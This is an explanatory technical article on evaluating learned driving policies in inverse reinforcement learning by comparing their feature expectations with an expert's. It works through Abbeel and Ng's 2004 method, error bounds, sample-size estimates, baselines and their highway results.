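# Judging a learned driving policy by its feature expectations when there is no true reward

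## Why a learned driver may have no reward to be scored on

A driving policy is a rule that gives a car's next action, or the probability of each action, in every situation the car can meet. Engineers often produce policies by reinforcement learning. They define a reward, a number for each situation that is higher the better the drive is going, and a computer searches for the policy that collects the most reward. Engineers can also use the reward to compare two finished policies, by running both and seeing which collects more.

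Apprenticeship learning starts from a person's driving instead of a given reward. This person is called the expert, even if they drive badly. In inverse reinforcement learning, one branch of the field, a computer infers from the recorded driving a reward that the expert might have been pursuing, then finds a policy that does well on it. Abbeel and Ng (2004) tried this on a simulated highway in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and surveys of the field still describe the experiment. Their learned drivers looked right, but Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score them on.

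### States, rewards and features

For example, a simulator might model a car on a three-lane highway in steps of a tenth of a second. The state describes the scene at one step, such as the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. The actions are the manoeuvres the car can make, such as steering to the left lane. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for this kind of problem, consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward and a discount factor.

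The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps (ten seconds) ahead counts about 37 percent as much as a collision now. The value of a policy is the discounted total of its rewards, averaged over many drives.

A feature is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the state. Suppose φ₁ is 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ is 1 when the car is touching another car and 0 otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s). With weights of 0.2 and −0.8, a step in the right lane has a reward of 0.2 without a collision and −0.6 with one.

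The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of the features themselves, again averaged over drives:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ]

There is one such number per feature. A car that never leaves the right lane has 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 for φ₁, the largest possible figure at this discount. The value of the policy follows in three steps:

V(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t) ]

= E[ Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t) ]

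= w · E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ] = w·μ(π)

The second line replaces the reward with the weighted sum. The third moves the weights outside the average, which is valid because they are constants and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If the reward has this form, two policies with the same μ have the same value, even if they drive differently from moment to moment.

Three invented drivers show how much then hangs on the weights.

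| Driver | μ (right lane, collision) | Value with w = (0.2, −0.8) | Value with w = (0.01, −0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always in the right lane, never hits a car | (100, 0) | 20 | 1 |
| B: in the right lane half the time, never hits a car | (50, 0) | 10 | 0.5 |
| C: always in the right lane, touching another car one step in 100 | (100, 1) | 19.2 | 0.01 |

The first set of weights ranks C, who keeps hitting cars, far above B, who never hits any, even though its penalty for a collision looks reasonable at four times the reward for being in the right lane.

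### Why nobody has written the reward down

Real driving involves trading off many more than two things. Abbeel and Ng list following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of frequent lane changes. Although they can drive, they admit they could not confidently give the weights. They add that the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as the driver's "personal happiness", but that is hard to compute from lanes and distances.

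Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a reward for driving is hard to write, partly because a drive has many attributes and partly because many parties have a stake in it, from passengers to cyclists to regulators, whose interests carry different weight in different places. They found no research on how to measure how well a reward conforms to those interests. They then reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, in which researchers had written a reward anyway. In 13 of them, the reward included hints about how to drive as well as measures of how the drive turned out. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The review also tested whether the rewards matched human judgment: where people agree that one drive is better than another,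 the reward should rank the two the same way. Most of the reward functions failed this test, as would the first column of values above.

This means that a hand-written reward needs to be justified before anyone uses it to score a driver. It doesn't prove that a good driving reward is impossible, and the review covers only hand-written rewards.

Watching the expert doesn't reveal the reward either. In a small example in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a driver's performance depends on the distance between cars through an unknown polynomial. Recordings show how often each distance occurs, but they don't determine the average reward of any driving policy. Inferring the reward from the expert's choices raises a related difficulty, because several rewards can make the same policy optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) includes this ambiguity in its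 definition of the problem.

### What closeness in features guarantees

The value of either driver may be out of reach, but the difference between them can still be bounded. This is the idea on which Abbeel and Ng built their method. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations and μ_L for those of the learned policy. The feature distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two vectors, ‖μ_L − μ_E‖₂, and suppose that it is at most ε. Then, for any weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1:

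|V_L − V_E| = |w·μ_L − w·μ_E|

= |w·(μ_L − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ_L − μ_E‖₂

≤ 1 · ε = ε

The first line uses the result that value equals w·μ, and the second collects terms. The third uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The last line uses the fact that a vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds the sum of its entries' absolute values, so ‖w‖₂ is at most 1. For example, the absolute values of the weights 0.2 and −0.8 sum to 1, while the vector's length is about 0.82.

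Suppose driver A from the table is the expert and a learned policy has μ_L = (98, 0.5). The feature distance between them is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06. With the first set of weights, the expert's value is 20 and the learned policy's is 19.2, a gap of 0.8. With the second set, the values are 1 and 0.485, a gap of about 0.52. No permitted weights can produce a gap larger than about 2.06, so an evaluator can bound the gap without knowing the true weights.

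The argument works only if the true reward is a weighted sum of features on the evaluator's list. If this is only approximately true, the learned policy can fall further behind the expert, by an amount at most proportional to the largest difference between the true reward and the weighted sum in any state. This additional gap is small when the difference is small, but it can be large if the reward depends heavily on something missing from the list, such as pedestrians. Because the features lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are capped, the reward at each step stays between −1 and 1, which sets the scale for ε.

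The proof does not require the expert to be optimal, or even competent. It shows that the learned policy performs at most ε better or worse than the expert, so close copies of reckless and careful drivers satisfy the bound equally well.

### The projection algorithm

It remains to find a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng give two versions of a procedure for this. The simpler one, the projection method, is a loop:

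1. Start with any policy, measure its μ, and call that point the current mix.
2. Take as weights the difference between the expert's μ and the current mix. This is the guess at the reward.
3. Find the best policy for that reward by reinforcement learning.
4. Measure the μ of the new policy.
5. Draw the line through the current mix and the new μ, and move the mix to the point on that line nearest to the expert.
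6. Stop if the remaining distance is at most ε; otherwise go back to step 2.

A made-up example with an empty road shows the movement. The two features are the right lane and the middle lane, and multiplying all feature expectations by 1 − γ turns them into shares of discounted driving time. The expert spends 60 percent of the time in the right lane, 30 percent in the middle lane and the rest in the left lane, so μ_E = (0.6, 0.3). The starting policy stays in the left lane, so its feature expectations are (0, 0), a distance of 0.67 from the expert's.

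In each round, the weights point from the current mix towards the expert, so they change as the mix moves. The first weights are (0.6, 0.3). The best policy for them stays in the right lane, at (1, 0), and the point on the line nearest the expert is (0.6, 0), which cuts the distance to 0.30. The weights then become (0, 0.3), because the mix now falls short of the expert only in the middle lane. The best policy for these weights stays in the middle lane, at (0, 1), so the mix moves to about (0.47, 0.22) and the distance falls to 0.15. Abbeel and Ng say that the loop need not recover the expert's true reward, and that their guarantee depends only on matching the features.

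The second version, called max-margin, replaces the projection with a quadratic program similar to the one used to train support vector machines. It finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin. In both versions, the loop provably stops after at most on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds, where k is the number of features. This bound grows only slightly faster than k, but halving ε roughly quadruples it.

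The algorithm produces a collection of policies, and in the example none of the three drives like the expert. There are two ways to get a single driver from the collection. The first is to mix the policies by picking one at random at the start of each drive and letting it control the car to the end. With the right probabilities, the mixture's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, so the guarantee above applies directly.

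The other way is to let a person examine the policies and choose one. The guarantee is then weaker. For any permitted weights, at least one policy in the collection has a value no more than ε below the expert's, but which policy that is depends on the weights, and the person has to recognise it by inspection.

### One experiment with a reward and one without

The first test in the 2004 paper had a known reward. An agent moved around a gridworld of 128 by 128 cells, choosing one of four directions at each step, but 30 percent of the time it made a random move instead. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 square regions and made one feature for each, equal to 1 when the agent was inside. They drew the true reward weights at random, giving each region a 90 percent chance of a zero weight and otherwise a number between 0 and 1, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. The expert was the optimal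 policy for that reward. The algorithm received the expert's trajectories but not the weights.

The researchers knew the true reward weights, however, so they could report each result as a fraction of the expert's value. On that scale, the algorithm came close to the expert after only a few sampled trajectories. A rival method, which repeated the expert's action in any state already observed and otherwise acted at random, needed far more. The score was the value of the best policy in the collection, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the weights.

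The highway test had no such weights. The learner's car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 miles an hour), faster than all the other traffic. Its five actions are steering to each of the three lanes and driving off the road, parallel to it, on the left or the right. Since the car cannot brake, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Of the fifteen features that describe the state, five record the car's position (three lanes and two verges) and ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, in whole car lengths from −7 to +2, where 0 means a collision.

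One of the authors drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, which at ten steps a second gave a single trajectory of 1,200 samples per style:

- Nice: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the verge.
- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
- Right lane nice: keep to the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars there.
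- Right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, and come back onto it to hit cars in the right lane.
- Middle lane: stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, which means crashing into those ahead.

They deliberately chose some unsafe styles to test whether the algorithm would reproduce whatever it was shown. For each style, they ran 30 iterations, solving the reinforcement learning step on a simplified, discrete version of the problem, then picked one policy by inspection.

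Abbeel and Ng report, as a qualitative finding, that the learned policy imitated the style in every case. They could not score it because, in their words, "no 'true' reward was ever specified or used". The demonstrator drove with a description of each style in mind, but no reward weights. Abbeel and Ng could have invented weights for each style afterwards, such as a point for every car that the nasty driver hits. But the score would then have measured agreement with those weights, and nothing in the two minutes of driving shows that they were the demonstrator's.

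The lack of a true reward is a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) recommends measuring success by the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, but notes that this requires the true reward and so works only on test problems where the reward is available. Comparing the two drivers action by action doesn't require a reward, but the survey warns that a policy can differ from the expert's in a single state, and that state may be the one where the right action is crucial. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey Abbeel co-wrote, still listed the choice of metric as an open question 14 years after the highway test.

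Instead of a score, the 2004 paper gives a table comparing the expert's average with the learned policy's for six of the 15 features. The two are mostly close. Below these averages, the table lists the weights that produced the chosen policy. The authors thought the weights generally made intuitive sense, though their theory guarantees nothing about them.

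## Choosing features and estimating the expert's averages

Before filling in a table like that one, an evaluator has to decide what to measure, on what scale, over how much driving and in what traffic. Each decision can change the feature distance even if both cars drive exactly as before. The evaluator then has to estimate the expert's averages from a limited number of demonstrations, and the error in that estimate affects every later comparison.

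### Which features to include

Researchers have chosen quite different features for nearly the same simulated highway. Abbeel and Ng's 15 features cover only lanes and distances. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used three: contact with another car, driving on the grass, and speed. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the state with 12 features, including whether the car is tailgating, but assumed that the reward depends only on the lane and on collisions. A reward of that form can't penalize tailgating unless it leads to a collision.

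Averages also hide variation. A driver who holds a steady 25 metres per second has the same average speed as one who spends half the time at 15 and half at 35. Adding the square of the speed as a feature separates them, since it averages 625 for the first driver and 725 for the second. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses every state variable, its square and the product of each pair of variables as candidate features. Two policies that match on the whole list have the same means, variances and covariances. The covariances matter in driving because a short gap is more dangerous at high speed, and separate averages of gap and speed don't show how often short gaps occur at high speed. For d variables, the list has d + d(d+1)/2 entries, so four variables (speed, gap, closing speed and position in the lane) give 14 features.

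### How to scale them

A speed in metres per second would far outweigh a collision feature that is either 0 or 1. The usual solution is to scale every feature to the same range, but the values within that range still have to be chosen. Syed and Schapire coded their three speeds as 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and collisions as 0 for contact and 1/2 otherwise. A step in contact with another car therefore changes the features by as much as a step at the lowest speed instead of the highest. They gave contact the lower number because their algorithm assumes that more of each feature is better. If it is unclear whether more of a feature is better or worse, they advise including both the feature and its negative. The feature distance doesn't depend on the sign.

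Choosing how to scale the features means making a partial judgement about the reward. Suppose an evaluator divides the lane features by ten and leaves the collision feature alone. Since the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the guarantee then covers only rewards in which being in a particular lane is worth at most 0.1 per step, while a collision can still lower the reward by up to 1. The evaluator may well believe this, but it is an assumption about what the expert wants.

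Leaving the features on equal scales is also an assumption. Brown and Niekum compared three policies with one safe demonstration, measuring each policy's distance from it by the largest difference in any single feature. A policy that deliberately hit cars scored as closer to the demonstration than one that never hit any but preferred the right lane. They explain that the collision feature is active less often than the lane features, so differences in lane choice dominated the comparison.

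### Discounted totals or fractions of time

A discount factor of γ = 0.99 may suit a planning algorithm, but it is an odd choice for judging a driver. At ten steps a second, the first minute of a drive carries 99.8 percent of the total weight, and a collision 90 seconds in counts about one ten-thousandth as much as one at the start.

The alternative is the plain fraction of time each feature is active. The expert figures in Abbeel and Ng's highway table look like these fractions rather than discounted totals. For the nice driver, the shares of the left lane, middle lane, right lane and right verge are 0.1325, 0.2033, 0.5983 and 0.0658. These correspond to 159, 244, 718 and 79 samples, which add up to exactly 1,200. Discounted averages would hardly ever correspond to whole numbers of samples like this.

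The earlier bound also works for time fractions, as long as all drives have the same length. It then limits the gap in average reward per step instead of the gap in discounted value. The evaluator needs to use the same measure for both drivers.

### Where to cut a drive

A discounted total runs over infinitely many steps, but recordings end. If the evaluator stops after H steps, the most that any feature can lose is

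γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1−γ)

Setting this equal to a tolerance ε gives H = log_γ(ε(1−γ)), the cut-off that Abbeel and Ng use. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 5 percent of the largest possible total, ε(1−γ) is 0.05 and H is about 298 steps, or about 30 seconds. Their two-minute demonstrations were easily long enough at this discount.

The collision feature can understate a crash if the simulator ends the drive at the first collision. A driver who crashes after five seconds records one step of contact, while one who scrapes along a barrier for a minute records 600. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the feature at 1 from the crash until the cut-off.

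### Making the traffic comparable

Feature expectations depend on the traffic as well as the policy. Suppose an expert spends 80 percent of the time in the right lane in light traffic and 40 percent in heavy traffic. If the recordings contain equal amounts of both, the expert's average is 60 percent. A perfect copy of this driver would average 50 percent if it were tested in heavy traffic three-quarters of the time, and the ten-point difference would come entirely from the different mix of traffic.

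In a simulator, the evaluator can start both drivers from the same scenes, with the same random seed for the other cars, and compare the drives in pairs. The scenes will diverge as the two cars act differently, and the result should include that divergence because it is an effect of the policy. With recordings from real roads, the evaluator can group the drives by traffic density, compare the drivers within each group, and combine the results using the same group proportions for both drivers.

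### How many demonstrations the estimate needs

The estimate of μ_E is the average over m demonstrated drives:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t^(i))

where s_t^(i) is the state at step t of drive i. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) splits the error of such an estimate into a truncation part, which shrinks as the drives get longer, and a sampling part, which shrinks as their number grows.

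Abbeel and Ng bound the sampling part with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its true mean. Multiplying a feature total by 1−γ puts it in that range, so for any one feature j and any margin τ:

P( (1−γ)|μ̂_j − μ_j| > τ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m)

The chance that at least one of k features misses by more than τ is at most the sum of the k separate chances. This is the union bound:

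P( any feature misses by more than τ ) ≤ 2k exp(−2τ²m)

The aim is a straight-line distance of at most ε/2 between μ̂_E and μ_E, which leaves the other half of ε for the distance at which the learning algorithm stops. If each of the k errors is at most ε/(2√k), the distance is at most √(k · ε²/(4k)) = ε/2. The margin is therefore τ = ε(1−γ)/(2√k). Write δ for the chance of failure that the evaluator will accept. Then:

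2k exp(−m(ε(1−γ))²/(2k)) ≤ δ

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

For 15 features, with ε(1−γ) = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 30/0.0025 = 12,000 and the logarithm is about 6.4. The formula therefore requires about 77,000 drives, or more than 2,500 hours at two minutes each. For a single drive, as in the highway test, it gives a margin of about 13.9, although the values of two policies can never differ by more than 1. The margin falls to 1 at about 192 drives, and with fewer drives the formula excludes nothing.

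Syed and Schapire give a bound without the leading k:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

The newer formula can omit the factor of k because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the error in a policy's value is never larger than the largest error in a single feature. However, ε′ is at most a third of ε, which multiplies the number of drives required by at least nine. For 15 features, the newer formula requires about 46,000 drives. For three features, as in the paper's simulator, it requires about 34,500, compared with 11,500 under the older formula.

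Evaluating a finished policy is easier than finding one. By the union bound with τ = 0.05, ln(600)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,280, drives are enough to estimate every feature's average to within 5 percent of its range. The error in the expert's value is then also at most 0.05 on the same scale.

Even this is more drives than we would need for most experts. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the numbers, so it must hold even for an expert who spends half the drives entirely in the right lane and the other half entirely out of it. If each feature's share instead varies between drives with a standard deviation of 0.1, a normal approximation that divides the 5 percent chance of failure among the 15 features gives about 2,100 drives, compared with 77,000 from the 2004 formula for the same precision. The union bound also overstates the number of drives needed because it ignores the links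 between features. The lane shares sum to 1, for example, so an error in one forces an error in another.

Brown and Niekum call such bounds "too loose to be useful in practice". They calculate that, on their gridworlds, Syed and Schapire's bound would require 23,146 demonstrations to match the limit their own method obtained from a single demonstration. Their printed formula gives closer to 12,000 for that task, which is still too many for the bound to be practical.

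### Intervals from whole drives

The evaluator can instead estimate the error from the variation in the demonstrations, but must be careful about what counts as one observation. If the nice driver's 1,200 samples were independent, the right-lane share of 0.598 would have a standard error of √(0.598 × 0.402/1,200), or 0.014, and a 95 percent interval of about ±0.03.

But a car in the right lane is almost certainly still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose the driver averages 25 seconds at a time in the right lane and about 17 seconds out of it, which also puts the car there 60 percent of the time. If the chances of leaving and returning don't change from step to step, neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.99. The 1,200 samples then estimate the average about as precisely as 1,200 × (1 − 0.99)/(1 + 0.99) ≈ 6 independent samples would, and the interval widens to roughly ±0.4.

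Whole drives, started separately, are much closer to independent. The average over many of them is approximately normal, and its standard error is the standard deviation between drives divided by √m. The evaluator can also use the bootstrap, which needs no formula for the error:

1. Draw m drives at random from the m recorded ones, putting each back before the next draw.
2. Average every feature over the drives drawn.
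3. Repeat this several thousand times and, for each feature, take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the averages.

Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, compared resampling whole episodes with resampling single steps. They estimated a policy's value in Cliff Walking, a toy gridworld, and checked each bootstrap's error distribution against the true one. Resampling episodes reproduced the true distribution closely, while resampling steps gave an irregular and incorrect one. They estimated values from a known reward, but a feature total has the same form as a total reward, and its steps depend on each other in the same way.

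Resampling whole drives gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few drives. For five drives with right-lane shares of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the bootstrap gives an interval of about ±0.12, while Student's t, the standard small-sample formula, gives ±0.20. With a single drive, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width, so the bootstrap can't put an error bar on the 2004 figures.

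Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, also warn that resampling episodes can give highly variable results when the sample is small. They instead estimate the probability of each next state from the data and generate new trajectories from those estimates. This method can use partial drives as well as complete ones, and it gave tighter intervals in most of their simulations. It assumes a finite set of states that the data cover well, which is hard to satisfy on a highway.

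### When the expert never collides

The bootstrap also fails for an event that never happened. If no recorded drive contains a collision, no resample does either, and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

A simple calculation gives a better answer. Suppose each of n independent samples contains a collision with probability p. The chance of seeing none is (1−p)^n, and the 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05:

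(1−p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1−p) ≈ −p for small p. The result is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended for n above 30 to surgeons who report operations without complications.

The nice driver had no collisions in 1,200 samples, which gives an upper limit of 0.0025, or 9 seconds of contact per hour of driving. A driver at that limit would be terrible, and even this limit is too low because the samples are not independent. If we count the whole drive as one observation, n is 1 and the approximation no longer works, but the exact equation gives p = 0.95. So after one clean two-minute drive, we cannot rule out that the driver hits something on 95 percent of such drives. After 300 clean drives, the limit falls to 1 percent of drives.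 The same arithmetic applies to miles on the road.

### The cost of a longer list

Each extra feature can help tell two drivers apart, but it also adds an average to estimate from the same drives. Going from 15 features to 30 raises the 2004 requirement from 77,000 drives to about 170,000. Adding the squares and pairwise products of 15 continuous variables would bring the total to 135 features and require about 930,000 drives. Syed and Schapire's bound grows much more slowly, from 46,000 drives for 15 features to 62,000 for 135, because the number of features appears only inside the logarithm.

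Unnecessary features also made learning worse in some experiments. In a gridworld, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it which regions had a non-zero reward, so that it could drop the rest. Baimukashev and colleagues tested their polynomial features on three control tasks with known rewards. On CartPole, where a policy scores a point for every step that it keeps a pole upright, up to 500, learning with the full list scored 115, while learning with a selected subset scored 455. They suggest that noise or chance correlations may have caused the full list's low score. On the other two tasks, the full list did about as well as the subset.

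One feature-selection method estimates the probability of each expert trajectory, then keeps the features that best predict it. This would be risky for a driving evaluation. If a careful expert never collides, the collision feature is 0 in every demonstration and doesn't help predict these probabilities. The method could therefore drop it, so the evaluator has to add it by hand.

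## Comparing the learned driver's feature expectations with the expert's

With the features chosen and the expert's averages estimated, the evaluator can run the learned driver and compare the two. There are five steps:

1. Pick starting scenes and traffic like the expert's, preferably from drives that played no part in training.
2. Run the policy from each scene for as long as the expert drove. One such run is a roll-out. If the policy or the traffic has a random element, run each scene several times.
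3. Compute every feature's total or share of time in each roll-out, then average over the roll-outs. This is the estimate μ̂_L.
4. Subtract the expert's average from the learned driver's for each feature, keeping the sign.
5. Combine the differences into one number, and report it next to the full list of differences.

The policy in step 2 must be the one that will drive the car. In the earlier empty-road example, the projection algorithm brought its mix of policies to within 0.15 of the expert, but the closest single policy, which always stays in the right lane, was 0.5 away. If a person picks that policy from the collection, the relevant distance is 0.5, not 0.15.

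### Three ways to combine the differences

Suppose an evaluator has 40 expert drives and 400 roll-outs, and measures three features as shares of driving time. The figures are invented.

| Feature | Expert | Learned | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the right lane | 0.600 | 0.640 | +0.040 | 0.030 | 1.3 |
| Less than a second behind the car ahead | 0.050 | 0.080 | +0.030 | 0.006 | 5.0 |
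| On the verge | 0.010 | 0.012 | +0.002 | 0.002 | 1.0 |

The standard error of each difference is √(s²/40 + s²/400), where s is the standard deviation between drives, which in this example is the same for both drivers. It is 0.18 for the right lane, 0.036 for short gaps and 0.012 for the verge.

The Euclidean (straight-line) distance used in the earlier guarantee is √(0.04² + 0.03² + 0.002²), or 0.050. Adding a feature can increase this distance but not reduce it, and if two features measure nearly the same thing, their shared difference counts twice.

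The largest single difference is 0.040, for the right lane. It also bounds the gap in reward between the drivers. Write d for the vector of differences, and assume as before that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1:

|w·d| ≤ Σ |w_j| |d_j|

≤ max|d_j| · Σ |w_j|

≤ max|d_j|

This bound is never looser than the Euclidean one, because no entry of a vector can exceed the vector's length. It is also exact, because a reward that depends only on the right lane would produce a gap of 0.040 per step. The largest single difference is therefore the better summary of the worst case for an evaluator who accepts the cap on the weights.

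Dividing each difference by its standard error ranks the features differently. The right-lane difference could easily be due to chance, but the difference in short gaps almost certainly isn't. The learned driver spends 60 percent more time tailgating, which neither of the other two summaries makes clear. With many features, some will differ by two standard errors by chance. For 15 features, a threshold of about 2.9 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5 percent.

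However, a small ratio doesn't establish a match. The 95 percent interval for the right-lane difference runs from about −0.02 to +0.10, so an evaluator who had chosen a tolerance of 0.05 can't conclude that the learned driver is within it, because the whole interval would have to fall inside the tolerance. More roll-outs would barely narrow the interval, because the 40 expert drives alone contribute a standard error of 0.028.

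### What a perfect copy and a random driver would score

To judge whether 0.050 is a large distance, the evaluator can divide the expert's recorded drives at random into two halves, measure the distance between their averages, and repeat with many different splits. The same person drove both halves, so any distance between them is due to chance.

This baseline needs a correction for the number of drives. For two sets of n₁ and n₂ drives by the same driver, the variance of the difference in feature j is s_j²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Adding up the features gives the average squared distance:

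E[distance²] = (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) · Σ s_j²

In the example, Σ s_j² is 0.0338. The comparison used 40 drives and 400 roll-outs, so a perfect copy would typically score √(0.0338 × 0.0275), or about 0.030. The learned driver's 0.050 is well above that. It would look like a perfect copy if judged against the typical difference between two halves of 20 drives each, which is √(0.0338 × 0.1), or 0.058.

If several people supplied the demonstrations, the evaluator can also split the drives by person, which shows how much feature expectations differ between two human drivers. The 2004 highway test had only one drive per style, so nobody can calculate either baseline for it.

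At the other end of the scale is a policy that chooses its actions at random. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, included one in a highway test with two experts. The "lawful" expert doesn't speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" expert doesn't speed near police cars. Speeds run from 1 to 4. These are some of their results:

| Policy | Distance from lawful expert | Average speed | Distance from outlaw expert | Average speed |
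|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL, their own method | 0.025 | 2.314 | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost (S), a rival method that starts from a speed feature | 0.088 | 2.410 | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 0.202 | 1.054 | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 0.220 | 1.053 | 0.184 | 1.053 |

The 2004 algorithm's distance of 0.202 is only slightly below the random policy's 0.220, so it had covered only 8 percent of the way from random driving to the lawful expert, while FIRL had covered 89 percent. Without the random policy for comparison, 0.202 might pass for a fair match.

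MMPBoost (S) covered 60 percent, and its average speed equals the lawful expert's to three decimal places. But when Levine and colleagues watched it drive, it sometimes sped in the right lane, the one thing the lawful expert avoids. The average speed doesn't show this because it leaves out where the car was going fast.

A random driver is an easy baseline to beat. A policy that holds its lane and speed would be harder to beat and is just as easy to run.

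### Why a match on the training drives is only a convergence check

The projection algorithm stops only when its training distance is at most ε, so the final distance is always small, however well or badly the learned policy drives. Abbeel and Ng plotted this distance for their gridworld to compare how fast their two versions of the algorithm converged.

The same is true of another common method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that many different distributions of behaviour can have the same feature totals. Their method picks the most random distribution that matches the expert's. The probability of a drive ξ with feature totals f(ξ) is then proportional to exp(w·f(ξ)), and the method chooses the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. If f̄_E is the average of the feature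 totals over the expert's drives, the quantity to maximize is the average log-probability:

L(w) = w·f̄_E − log Σ_ξ exp(w·f(ξ))

To improve the weights, the computer follows the gradient, which is the rate of change of L with each weight. Differentiating the logarithm gives the model's own average of the features:

∂L/∂w = f̄_E − Σ_ξ f(ξ) P(ξ|w)

= f̄_E − E_w[f]

The gradient is the expert's feature expectations minus the learned ones, at least where actions have predictable outcomes. It is zero at the best weights, so the two must match there. *HAD-Gen* (2025), a method for generating human-like traffic, uses the same gradient and averages the model's features over generated drives that start in the same state as the human one. A tiny difference on the training drives therefore shows that the optimizer converged.

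The remaining difference may also come from a setting in the software. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) describes a fit that subtracts a penalty of 0.001‖w‖² from the average log-probability to keep the weights small. When the gradient of this penalized objective is zero, each feature with a weight above zero still has a difference of 0.002 times its weight. A weight of 5 would leave a difference of 0.01, regardless of how well the model drives.

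A policy can also match patterns that appeared in the training drives only by chance. Suppose its feature averages exactly equal those of the 40 expert drives in the example. If the same expert made 40 new drives, the policy's averages would typically differ from the new ones by √(0.0338 × (1/40 + 1/40)), or 0.041, even in identical traffic. The evaluator therefore needs held-out demonstrations, which are expert drives that the learning algorithm never received. Holding out random moments from the same drives isn't enough, because neighbouring moments are nearly identical.

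New traffic is a harder test. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun studied a driver who goes as fast as possible but doesn't exceed twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. They had written the reward for this task, so they could score each method by its expected value difference, which is how much true reward it loses compared with the best policy. They scored every learned reward on the training road and on four new random roads, and repeated each test eight times.

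With discrete features, their new method did only modestly better than the older ones on the training road, but much better on the new roads. They concluded that the older methods had found a reasonable reward for the training road but expressed it through the wrong features. For example, if most police vehicles happened to be in the left lane during training, a penalty for speeding in that lane would work nearly as well on that road as a penalty for speeding near police, but would fail on other roads. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that are hard for rewards built as weighted sums, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks. Their method did about as well from human demonstrations as from computer-generated ones.

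Without a true reward, an evaluator can use this design but can't compute the score. They have to compare the learned driver's feature expectations with the expert's on the new roads instead, so the expert has to drive those roads too.

### The 2004 table, worked through

Abbeel and Ng report six features (collision, the three lanes and the two verges) for each of their five driving styles. The expert rows are fractions of the 1,200 samples in each demonstration, and the learned rows are averages over simulated drives. Abbeel and Ng give no summary distance, but we can calculate one from these figures. The last column is the learned driver's distance from the nearest expert of a different style.

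| Style | Time in collision, expert | Time in collision, learned | Euclidean distance | Largest single difference | Nearest other expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | 0.051 | 0.042 (left lane) | 0.308 (nasty) |
| Nasty | 11.67% | 13.32% | 0.187 | 0.147 (middle lane) | 0.192 (nice) |
| Right lane nice | 0% | 0% | 0.053 | 0.039 (right lane) | 0.341 (nice) |
| Right lane nasty | 6.00% | 5.69% | 0.037 | 0.028 (right verge) | 0.626 (right lane nice) |
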